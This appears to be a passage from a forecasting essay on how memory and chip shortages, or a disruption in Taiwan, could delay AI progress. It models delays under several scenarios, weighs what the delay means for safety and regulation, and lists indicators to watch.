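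Chips would still matter even after a large speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. Since training compute didn't grow any faster, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and researchers matter about equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. So it takes something like ten times the labor to double the pace when compute doesn't grow any faster, which makes labor a poor replacement for chips.

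Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit for Anthropic's speed-up. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. After accounting for those extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the speed-up. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it uses for experiments, so Tadepalli infers the increase from the company's incentives. The inference is consistent with the rapid growth in Anthropic's compute purchases during 2026.

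Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

After a year of 2.5-fold growth instead of 4-fold, a lab has 37.5 percent less compute than it planned. If it cuts research compute by the same proportion, software progress is by then about 19 percent slower. That raises the delay at the end of the year from a little over 2 months to nearly 3. In the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, the delay eventually reaches the full 4 months as the missed experiments add up.

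By the same formula, 47 percent more research labor would make up for the missing chips. AI agents may well supply that much, but most of it would have come without a shortage, so it doesn't count as a response to one. AI assistance does shorten the delay by speeding up overall progress. If progress is twice as fast, a lab needs only about half as long to make up the same amount of missing compute.

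Greenblatt's formula assumes that labor can partly replace compute at any scale. If experiments can't shrink below a certain size, extra researchers would soon have nothing to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses changes in the relative price of researchers and chips at the leading labs to estimate how far labor and compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive.

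They also asked whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in chips or staff. In their rough calibration, this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared and is rising. Below 15 percent, a lab that wants to keep accelerating still needs more compute every year. Two of the co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

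A delay of about 3 months is a reasonable estimate for the example year. The delay would be shorter at a lab that protects research by limiting its customers, as Anthropic seems to have done in spring 2026.

### Three ways the shortages could go

The table shows the delay from each formula in three cases. The longer delay applies if research slows in proportion to compute, and the shorter one applies if algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless of compute.

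| Scenario | Yearly growth in compute | Duration | Delay | Inputs that are judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing memory shortage | World: 1.9 times instead of 2.2 | 2027 | 1–2 months | Memory's share of budgets, duration |
| Successive bottlenecks | World: 2.0 times instead of 2.6 | 2027–2030 | 6–13 months | The slower growth rate, duration |
| Leading labs run out of headroom | OpenAI and Anthropic: 2.6 times instead of 4 | 2 years from early 2029 | 4–7 months | The labs' growth until then, their maximum share |

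In the memory scenario, the world has about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and cloud companies' budgets rise by half in 2027. Chipmakers would add 64 million H100-equivalents that year if memory's share of spending stayed at its 2026 level, but that share rises to about 60 percent, so they add only 48 million. A forecaster who had extended the recent 2.5-fold growth in new compute would be off by nearly 4 months, though part of that error would come from slower budget growth. After one more year, the shortage would have lasted about as long as the longer demand-led shortages of the past.

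If new compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2028, chipmakers would have to add about 3.7 times as much that year as in 2027 to make up this delay. That would require spare packaging and wafer capacity as well as new memory fabs, so a full recovery within a year looks unlikely. The leading labs might lose nothing in the meantime, because they can outbid others for the available chips.

The second scenario assumes that another limit takes over each time one eases. Electric power might replace memory as the main limit in 2028, followed by leading-edge wafers or the EUV machines needed to make them. No source supports the scenario's exact growth figure of 2.0 times a year, which lies between today's growth and the much slower growth that some forecasts expect by 2031. Using 2.3 instead would cut the longer delay from 13 months to 6.

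In the third scenario, nothing goes wrong with supply. OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year until they use about 70 percent of the world's total, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total does. Each year after they reach that limit adds 2 to 4 months of delay. If they grow 3.4-fold a year, which fits their 2026 spending better, they won't reach the limit until about the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

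The delays can't simply be added together, because the scenarios interact. If the world's compute only doubles each year from 2027 while the two labs keep quadrupling theirs, by the spring of 2028 they can no longer increase their share of it. Their growth then falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, which delays them by up to 6 months for every year it lasts.

### A disruption in Taiwan

Most of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, so a blockade, a war or a severe earthquake there could stop most AI chip production at once. Existing chips would keep running, but the total number of AI chips would almost stop growing.

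Suppose a disruption removes 90 percent of new AI chips. The world's compute then grows by 16 percent in a year instead of 160 percent, and by the first formula the delay is about 10 months. If the disruption lasts two years, the delay is about 18 months. It could be much longer if the fabs were destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, because construction takes about three and permits and other preparations can add years. The effects of less severe events pass quickly, as they did for memory buyers after the 1999 earthquake.

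A forecaster should state the probability of a war over Taiwan, and the delay it would cause, separately from the expected delay from ordinary shortages. If the chance of a four-year delay were 1 percent a year (an illustration, not an estimate), it would add only half a month to the average delay for each year of exposure. Most likely nothing would happen, but a war would make most forecasts of AI compute wrong by years, and the average describes neither outcome. A war would also change what governments do with the chips they have, which no formula for compute growth covers.

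### Should people concerned with safety count on the delay?

If AI is dangerous partly because it develops faster than people can test and regulate it, a shortage that delays it by a few months is useful. A shortage also requires no treaty, law or agreement between rivals, and a lab can't evade it by hiding a data center. A few months' delay may matter more now than it used to. If METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, the company now makes as much progress in three months as it did in six before October 2025.

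Nobody chooses when a shortage slows AI scaling, so the slowdown may come before anyone knows how to use the extra time. It could also end abruptly. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold one year and 6.4-fold the next as new factories open, while algorithms improve 3-fold a year throughout. In the second year, a developer's effective compute would grow 19-fold, compared with 12-fold if compute had grown a steady 4-fold a year. Regulators would have a much harder year after a quieter one. Several of the new memory fabs should reach volume production in 2028, so a jump like this is possible, though it would probably be smaller.

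A shortage could also delay safety research outside the leading labs by more than it delays the most capable models, because much of that research depends on rented chips and rents would rise. The shortage would also leave fewer companies at the frontier, which might make them easier to oversee but would make it harder for outsiders to check what they say.

In a shortage, labs can protect their research by serving fewer customers, so the work that drives progress may be the last affected. Deliberate limits could target that work directly, and Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research compute favors regulations that restrict it.

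The memory shortage is likely to cause a delay smaller than the disagreement about how fast AI is progressing, and it may not delay the leading labs at all. Anyone preparing for more capable AI should therefore set deadlines as if the chips will arrive on time.

### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New AI compute sold per year, once Nvidia's Rubin ships in volume | Grows less than 1.5-fold | The memory scenario is too optimistic |
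| HBM prices | Stay high after ordinary DRAM falls | The shortage will last longer for AI than for phones and PCs |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's compute | Above 40% by the end of 2027 | Their headroom could run out by about 2029 |
| Research share of the labs' compute | Falls while customers still face usage limits | The shortage is beginning to slow research |
| Capability scores compared with growth in research compute | Scores keep their pace while compute slows | Delays will be near the short end of the ranges |

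The last of these would do the most to settle the dispute over research, but it is the hardest to observe because it requires several quarters of slower compute growth and figures on research compute that the labs rarely publish. Chip sales and memory prices come out every quarter, so they will probably be the first sign that a forecast needs changing.
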